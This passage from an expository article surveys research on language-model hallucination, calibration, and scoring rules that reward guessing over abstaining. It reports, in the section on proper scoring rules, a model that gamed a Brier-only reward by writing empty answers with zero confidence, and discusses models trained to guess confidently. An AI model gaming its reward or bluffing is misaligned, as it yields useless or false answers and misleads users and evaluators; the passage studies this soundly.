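Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the mixture that the model misjudges. The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})|$, is the difference between how often the model writes statements from the set of accepted statements $\mathcal{A}$ and how often they occur in training text.

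The proof has a separate case for each of the two ways of misjudging a statement. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice its $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ share of the mixture.

The judge can also reject valid statements. If the rejected valid statements make up a share $r$ of training text, they make up $r/2$ of the mixture. By the definition of $\delta$, the model generates rejected statements with a total probability of at least $r-\delta$. Valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest of that probability falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

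This holds for any kind of language model and any cause of misjudgment, including missing facts or a model that is too simple. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. Those two words are "out of" after both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

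### Why training makes the miscalibration small

The bound would mean little if $\delta$ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps it small. Suppose one multiplies the probability of every accepted statement by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-p(\mathcal{A})\log s+\log\bigl(s\,\hat p(\mathcal{A})+1-\hat p(\mathcal{A})\bigr),$$

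and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(\mathcal{A})-p(\mathcal{A})$, which is $\delta$ apart from its sign. If accepted statements make up 70% of training text but only 60% of what the model writes, a small increase in $s$ lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1. Training that can make this simple adjustment should continue until $\delta$ is close to zero.

A small $\delta$ is a very weak form of calibration, since it compares the model with the text at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero. This makes the theorem stronger, because the bound applies even to models that fail stricter tests of calibration.

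### The singleton-rate bound

The remaining step is to show that a judge must often fail on arbitrary facts. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, it could be any of the 365 possible dates. A judge that accepts a share $q$ of those dates rejects the real birthday with probability $1-q$ and accepts a wrong date with probability $q$. True and false statements carry equal weight in the mixture, so the judge is wrong half the time on average, whatever the value of $q$. Doubling the judge's error rate over all facts gives roughly the share missing from the training data, which the singleton rate estimates.

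The 2025 version of the bound also allows for prompts and for training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

The table gives the value of each term for questions about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
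| $\text{sr}$ | Singleton rate: the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know" | 0.2000 |
| $2/W$ | At most two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), divided by $W$, the smallest number of wrong answers to any question | 2/364 = 0.0055 |
| $(6\ln N+35)/\sqrt N$ | Allowance for chance in a training set of $N$ examples | 0.0146 |
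| $\delta$ | Miscalibration at the single threshold | Not specified |

A base model, trained only to predict text, would therefore give a false birthday in at least 18.0% minus $\delta$ of its responses. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would, with the same 99% probability, err in at most 20.1% of its responses in this example, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

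The allowance for chance grows quickly as the dataset shrinks. With a million examples the bound falls to 7.7%, and with 10,000 it falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. The earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala has a much smaller allowance for chance but isn't useful for birthdays. With one true date for every 364 false ones, its third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82.

The theory covers only some hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that most books and articles are mentioned many times in a large body of text, so their singleton rate should be low. The bound therefore doesn't explain why models invent references, a well-known kind of hallucination. They suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible. They don't measure the singleton rate of a real training set, so the 20% in the example is an assumption.

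### Why only base models have to err

Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable for all language models. A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The bound allows this because such a system has a large $\delta$.

Three hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Each has memorized every birthday in its training data. Every answer in the training data is a date. Of the new questions, 80% are about people in that data and 20% are about people who are not.

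| Response about an unfamiliar person | Confidence in the date given | Share of these dates that are right | False answers among all responses | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, with equal probability | 0.27% | 0.27% | 19.9% | 0 |
| One arbitrary date, with certainty | 100% | 0.27% | 19.9% | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0% | 0.20 |

A model that spreads its birthday guesses evenly across the year makes as many false statements as one that settles on a single date, even though the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is extremely overconfident. Neither has any information about the birthdays, so confidence doesn't affect whether a guess is right. Without new information, a model can reduce its false statements only by abstaining.

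The abstaining model has a $\delta$ of 0.20 because the training text contains dates for unfamiliar people and the model never gives dates for them. When it gives a date for anyone else, it is fully confident and always right, so its answers are perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. The theorems by Kalai and his colleagues concern a different kind of calibration, which is how closely the model's output matches the frequencies of statements in text. A model can lose this kind of calibration without becoming overconfident in its answers.

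Overconfidence can still cause false statements in a system that abstains when its confidence is low. The system would withhold dates from the model that spreads its guesses evenly, but not from the overconfident model. Post-training could teach a model to abstain this way, though Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of scoring models reward guessing instead.

### Giving up calibration is not enough

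The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* might suggest that a miscalibrated model would do better. The overconfident model in the table shows that it need not, and Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this. They consider the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most $K$ statements are true and $|U|$ statements are absent from the data, then on average at least

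$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}$$

of that probability goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. With 1,000 true statements and a million absent ones, at least 99.9% of the probability would go to falsehoods.

The result assumes that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. Under this assumption, a model can hallucinate less only by writing fewer of them. Miscalibration reduces hallucination if it moves probability from these statements to ones in the training data, and increases it if it moves probability the other way.

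### The sense in which base models are calibrated

Whether this theory describes real models depends partly on whether base models are calibrated. The theory concerns the total probability a model gives a fact across all its wordings, so calibration on individual tokens is not enough. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models are naturally calibrated at the token level but write mostly gibberish.

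As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Those results concern the letters A to D, so they are only indirect evidence that $\delta$ is small in free text. Kalai and colleagues do not measure $\delta$ in a language model in the paper, and Vempala described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence, because they grouped differently worded answers by meaning and then measured the calibration of whole answers.

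Their explanation resembles the argument about $\delta$. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to certain questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. It could lower its training loss by reducing the probability of every wording of its preferred answer. Training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. But to make the adjustment, the model needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word.

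Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, one of which was chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a full sentence. They became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, usually because they were underconfident. A model often cannot predict its final answer before it has done this reasoning.

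Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. The less accurate models weren't noticeably worse calibrated, so overconfidence can't explain why they made more mistakes than the others.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on sets of questions, which does not test the singleton-rate bound because the bound is based on how often statements appear in training text. A direct test requires controlling which facts appear in a model's training text and how often.

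### Experiments with a controlled singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) aimed to control the singleton rate. (This is Miranda Miao, not the Miao who studied overconfidence in translation models.) They took facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts were repeated, they created training sets of 10,000 examples with different singleton rates. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it and so can easily attach the director of one film to the year of another.

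In Miao and Kearns's experiment, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. The direction agrees with the theory, but a calibrated model should have hallucinated much more. When every fact is a singleton and there are 10,000 examples, Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate is about 93% minus miscalibration, so a rate of 50% is possible only if miscalibration was above 40 percentage points. Miao and Kearns also found that miscalibration increased with the singleton rate. The experiment supports the link between rare facts and hallucination, but it does not show what a well-calibrated model would do.

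They also fine-tuned four transformer models, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies. The models were two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates again hallucinated less, and they also learned the facts faster.

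### Overconfidence that reduced hallucination

Miao and Kearns then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. In the bigram models, they gave extra weight to some training examples while leaving the singleton rate unchanged. Adding weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. When they added the same weight to every example, the relative frequencies were the same as before and the hallucination rate returned to its original level, so the benefit came from favoring some facts over others.

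Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of the smaller T5 model's training. The singleton rate before repetition was 27.65%. Miscalibration rose and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They explain this as selective overconfidence, meaning that the model became more likely to write the repeated facts and less likely to make statements it was unsure about.

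This result contradicts any general rule that more confidence means more hallucination, but the repeated facts were all true. The model gave those statements too much probability, writing them more often than their frequency in the original data justified, but it was not overconfident about whether they were true. If the repeated examples had been false, the same method would presumably have increased hallucination.

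The hallucination rate can fall without the model learning anything new. Suppose a model knows ten facts and writes each of them 7% of the time, while the other 30% of its statements are false. If repetition makes one fact five times as likely relative to everything else, that fact rises to 27% of the output and false statements fall to 23%. The model states that fact more often, but it would still make up an answer if asked about anything outside the ten facts.

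Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models wrote freely. They also tested recall by having the models complete sentences, such as one about a person's birthday. After the repetition, the error rate on the recall test stayed about the same. With ordinary training it kept falling, though hallucination in free text remained higher than with repetition. The recall test is probably more relevant for a chatbot that mostly answers specific questions, and repetition brought no lasting benefit on that test.

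The timing that worked for T5 failed for GPT-2:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Repetition at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, both sizes | Little or no effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no effect |
| GPT-2, both sizes | 8% to 10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no effect |

Late repetition increased hallucination in GPT-2, so this way of adding miscalibration does not reliably help. GPT-2 is also closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% reduction in T5 may not predict how repetition would affect them.

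The paper's introduction reports that repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations ($p<0.01$), but the test described in the results section compares the pattern of miscalibration before and after repetition. This test shows that repetition changed the models' calibration, but it does not test whether hallucination fell by more than chance would explain.

### Unfamiliar statements that are true

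The films and biographies fit the theory well because knowing one entry is little help in predicting another. Many real facts are less arbitrary. A chemist can make a good guess about a new material from similar ones, so some statements absent from the training data are much more likely to be true than others.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the theory to such cases. They assume that each promising new statement has a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected ratio of true to false statements that a model writes from this group must then lie between

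$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If every such statement has an even chance, the model makes one discovery for every hallucination.

They fine-tuned two models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose the formula of a material from its chemical elements and desired properties. A singleton was a combination of elements that appeared only once in the training set. Both models found more of the correct new formulas as the singleton rate rose. In a further test on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b also hallucinated more as the rate rose. This supports the link between singletons and hallucination with real scientific data and a much larger model than Miao and Kearns used.

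When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second-stage data three or five times instead of once, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and a higher singleton rate no longer led to more discoveries. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons but hurt when there were many. Making a model favor familiar statements may therefore prevent some hallucinations but also keep it from producing true statements that it could otherwise have worked out.

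## How post-training and scoring reward confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to teach models to abstain because the tests developers compete on give points for right answers and none for admitting ignorance. On this view, models learn to guess confidently after pretraining because guessing raises their scores, and the remedy is to change the scoring.

### Why abstaining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

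Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model has $k$ plausible answers, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and at least one of them is right. Then

$$\text{expected score of abstaining}=0,$$

$$\text{expected score of the best guess}=\max_i\,\Pr(r_i\text{ is right})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{k}>0.$$

The second line holds because $k$ probabilities that add up to at least 1 cannot all be below $1/k$. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

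The reward for guessing varies widely. On 1,000 questions about birthdays the model doesn't know, guessing earns about 3 points and produces about 997 false statements. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing earns about 250 points.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards treat abstention. Nine gave it no credit, including multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, where a model's change to a program must pass a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, replies that don't help the user get 3 or 4, and fair replies with flaws such as hallucinations get 5 or 6, so an abstention could still score lower than a false answer.

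This sample of tests was small and hand-picked, and it provides little evidence about how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's announcement of the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that accuracy rankings motivate developers to build models that guess. They report no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model's behavior.

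### Right-or-wrong rewards in training

The connection is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of response $i$, $R_i$ its expected reward, and $\bar R$ the average reward over everything the model might respond. Training then pushes the score $z_i$ behind each response by an amount proportional to

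$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(R_i-\bar R).$$

An abstention earns 0, so its push is $-\pi_i\bar R$, which is negative as long as the model sometimes answers correctly. In the hypothetical example below, the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and its average reward starts at 0.17.

| Response | Chance of being right | Probability at the start | Push | Probability in the end |
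|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 30% | 0.50 | +0.065 | 1 |
| Second choice | 10% | 0.20 | −0.014 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0.30 | −0.051 | 0 |

Cross-entropy training on accurate text would teach the model to give the first choice with a probability of 0.30, while reward training continues until the model always gives that choice. This raises the share of right answers from 17% to 30%, but it also raises the share of false answers from 53% to 70%.

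The model also becomes extremely overconfident by the sampling measure, since all its samples agree on an answer that is right 30% of the time. But the added false statements come from guessing where the model used to abstain, and there would be just as many if it stated 30% confidence in every guess. A reward for guessing can therefore increase hallucination without any overconfidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses as right or wrong. The most direct evidence comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which trained three small models with several rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, while some rewards that also scored the model's confidence produced good calibration.

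*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did. Most of the models' confidence values were close to 1 before reinforcement learning and stayed there afterward, so in this case it did not create the overconfidence but failed to correct it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

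GPT-4, released in 2023, was an early example of a model that became overconfident in post-training. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's plots show a much weaker match after reinforcement learning.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison with six newer models whose weights anyone can download. They tested each model on questions from the MMLU exam collection in three setups: the base model, the post-trained model with plain text, and the post-trained model with the chat format that users normally see. The averages and the results for three of the six models are below.

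| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained, plain text | Calibration error, post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Average of six | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

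The calibration error more than tripled on average after post-training, and most of the increase appeared even without the chat format. This error covers the probabilities of all four options, so it is not comparable with one based only on the chosen answer. The post-trained models gave fewer wrong answers, even though their probabilities were less reliable. Because every model had to choose an option, extra confidence could not lead a model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, as it could in a conversation.

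Post-training usually has several stages, and this comparison doesn't separate them. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) offers a theory of which stages cause overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, so it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training examples. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whichever response earns even slightly more reward, until the model is nearly certain to give it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses and widens the gap between their probabilities, regardless of how probable either should be.

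Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in each of these ways on the same data, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They averaged the results over seven tasks. For tasks with free-text answers, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when judging whether its own answer is correct.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
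| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. Calibration error fell with both methods, which they attribute to the rise in accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not test how reinforcement learning affects a well-calibrated model. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair poor calibration, at least on the kinds of questions used in training.

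Supervised fine-tuning can also make models overconfident. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, had this effect on MMLU. Their result may differ from that of Xie and colleagues because of the training data. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, while a model trained on ordinary instruction data learns to match the confidence of example responses on other subjects.

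Human preference for confident answers may be another cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during reinforcement learning, tended to give confident responses higher scores whether or not they were correct. Changing the benchmarks would not remove this incentive.

### Greater confidence in the model's own answers

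Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average over the six models, confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer by 15.8 percentage points when measured by the probability of the word "true", 18.1 points when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

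The headline figure of "up to 26%" is an average for the most affected method. Results for individual models on the verbal scale ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B.

The proposed remedy is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model for a confidence rating. This lowered the calibration error by about 10, 18 and 26 points with the three methods. It needs no retraining, but it leaves the answer unchanged.

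The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers had the models rate all four options of each question in turn, rather than only the answers they chose. Three quarters of these options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved calibration. In the chat format, the answers the models chose were right 73% of the time, which leaves less excess confidence to remove.

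### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

In a preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence varied with the difficulty of the task. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where 58.6% of answers were right, and when judging a set of answers of which about half were deliberately false. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. A general habit of bluffing should instead make models overconfident on both easy and hard questions.

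Psychologists have long known of this hard–easy effect in people. It can arise without any reward for guessing, because confidence changes less than accuracy, as in the task of predicting a person's age at death. All 11 models had been through post-training, so the study can't show whether their base versions had the same fault.

The same study contains evidence against blaming reinforcement learning in general. Across all versions of the age-at-death task, the five reasoning models stated an average confidence of 53.5%, and their actual chance of success was 54.2%. For the six ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The reasoning models were better calibrated, even though developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce them. The task may suit reasoning models, since a model can work out the probability from what it knows about life expectancy.

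Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, claim that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident by committing it to an early mistake. But when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning, its overconfidence was greatest with no reasoning, at 49 percentage points, and smallest with the most reasoning, at about 25. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%.

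The claim rests instead on the calibration error, which was highest with brief reasoning. But the published errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, are smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which is impossible under the paper's formula because it takes a weighted average of absolute gaps. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and models may have given unusable ones more often when they were unsure. The study is therefore poor evidence that reasoning causes overconfidence.

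Recent models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models in July 2026 to match three short exam answers to the ages and genders of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a stated confidence of 88%. Three texts are far too few to rank models, but the contrast suggests that post-training need not produce overconfidence.

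### Scoring with a stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

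| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The September 2025 paper states a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score whenever confidence exceeded two thirds.

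The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have done so too. Earlier hallucination tests mostly left the penalty unstated. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, so that developers can agree on what counts as good behavior. They also want mainstream benchmarks to apply the rule, arguing that a few separate hallucination tests have little influence beside many accuracy tests that reward guessing.

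The rule also tests whether a model can act on its confidence. If it can, it should abstain more often as the threshold rises, and the share of its answers that are correct should exceed the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. It doesn't require the model to state a probability, and it avoids the problem of comparing many wordings of the same answer.

Changing a confidence threshold has little effect on a model whose confidence is always near 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3-4B look up documents for trivia questions whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which it looked up documents only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

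OpenAI's announcement illustrates how much an accuracy score can leave out by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last four rows of the table are derived from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong among attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
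| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it made almost three times as many errors. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. But even gpt-5-thinking-mini got more than half of the questions it answered wrong, so if the penalty equaled the credit, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

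The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, and neither had been told about a penalty, so comparing them does not test the effect of scoring. Under the proposed rule, both could have adjusted their behavior to the threshold.

### Hallucination and abstention rates in late 2026

Some widely followed rankings now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is threshold scoring with $t=0.5$. The test is one of nine in the company's Intelligence Index, so guessing can lower a model's overall ranking.

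When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later the highest score was 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

The test's hallucination rate has an unusual definition, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

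The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are false. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one wrongly has a rate of 100%, and a model that never answers has a rate of 0%.

The table gives results for the updated test at the start of November 2026. Figures marked with a tilde are estimates from the company's rounded results.

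| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~22% | ~10% | ~69% | 46 |

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for Carbon and attributed it to this test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's rate as 11%, and the 4% rate belongs to the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. The mistake may come from confusing the two models, or from confusing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, which was between 4% and 5%.

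Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gave far more right answers and roughly ten times as many wrong ones. The leading models evidently differ in both what they know and how willing they are to guess. It isn't clear from these results whether the difference comes from the rewards each company used in training.

### The price of caution

Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and the best one depends on the situation, since a wrong suggestion for a film title does little harm but a wrong drug dose could be fatal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for errors would reflect such harms, but they consider this impractical because that penalty varies with the problem, the application and the users. They prefer explicit thresholds even if the numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

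Stating the threshold in the instructions makes the test fair, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when no threshold is given. A model could learn to abstain when told of a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. Developers would still have to choose how cautious a model should be by default in ordinary conversations.

Withholding answers below a confidence threshold also withholds some that would have been right. If a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, a threshold of 0.75 prevents about 30 false answers and withholds about 70 correct ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how easily the user could have checked the answers. A programmer whose tests catch faulty changes may find a failed attempt more useful than no attempt.

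Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows this trade-off in results on the original set of questions. Argon's hallucination rate was 15%, against 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it answered only 50% of the questions correctly, against Astra's 63%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra. Astra would lead by 13 points if wrong answers carried no penalty, while Argon would lead by about 21 if each one lost 3 points. Some of Argon's lower accuracy may reflect missing knowledge, and some may come from withholding answers it would have got right.

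A choice between answering and abstaining is also too simple. A model that can't reliably give the exact date of a birthday might still be able to place it in autumn, which would be more useful than a precise guess or "I don't know". A long biography may contain one false date among fifty correct facts. Kalai and colleagues mention such cases as limits of their framework, which counts any response containing a falsehood as an error.

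## Training models to match their confidence to their accuracy

If a model states how likely its answer is to be right, users can choose how much confidence to require before relying on it. This works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, and several training methods aim to improve their accuracy. Researchers often present these methods as remedies for hallucination, but a good result can mean any of three things: the model states its confidence more accurately, abstains more often, or gives fewer false answers at the same coverage (the share of questions it answers).

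In this invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and training changes only the confidence it states.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | False answers if it answers everything | False answers if it gives only its 50 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: 95% for every answer | 0.35 | 40 | about 20 |
| After training: 60% for every answer | 0 | 40 | about 20 |
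| After training: 80% for one half, 40% for the other | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but it still gives all 40 of its false answers and can only withhold answers at random. The model in the third row is just as well calibrated, but its confidence also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so withholding the less confident half of its answers removes 30 of the 40 false ones.

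### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if stating the true chance of being right gives the lowest expected penalty. A common choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is $(q-c)^2$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected penalty and its slope are

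$$E(q)=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2,\qquad \frac{dE}{dq}=-2p(1-q)+2(1-p)q=2(q-p).$$

The expected penalty falls as $q$ rises toward $p$ and increases once $q$ passes $p$, so it is lowest at $q=p$. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 when it states 30% confidence and 0.57 when it states 90%.

If a model is rewarded only for correctness, its expected reward is $p$, the probability that its answer is correct, whatever confidence it states. It therefore has no incentive to state 30% rather than 90%. Some plausible penalties are worse than none, such as the absolute difference $|q-c|$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is $p+q(1-2p)$, which is linear in $q$, so the model minimizes it by stating 100% whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever $p$ is below.

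The Brier score is not enough by itself. If a model accurately states its probability $p$ of being right, its expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = 0$, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they used the Brier score as the only reward to train a model that had been right 63% of the time. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which left both its calibration error and its accuracy at zero.

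### A reward for correctness and calibration

Damani and colleagues therefore combined the two goals in one reward:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

An honest model's expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The expected rewards of an honest model show that the balance between the two parts of the reward matters. The logarithmic penalty in the last column is $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

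| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
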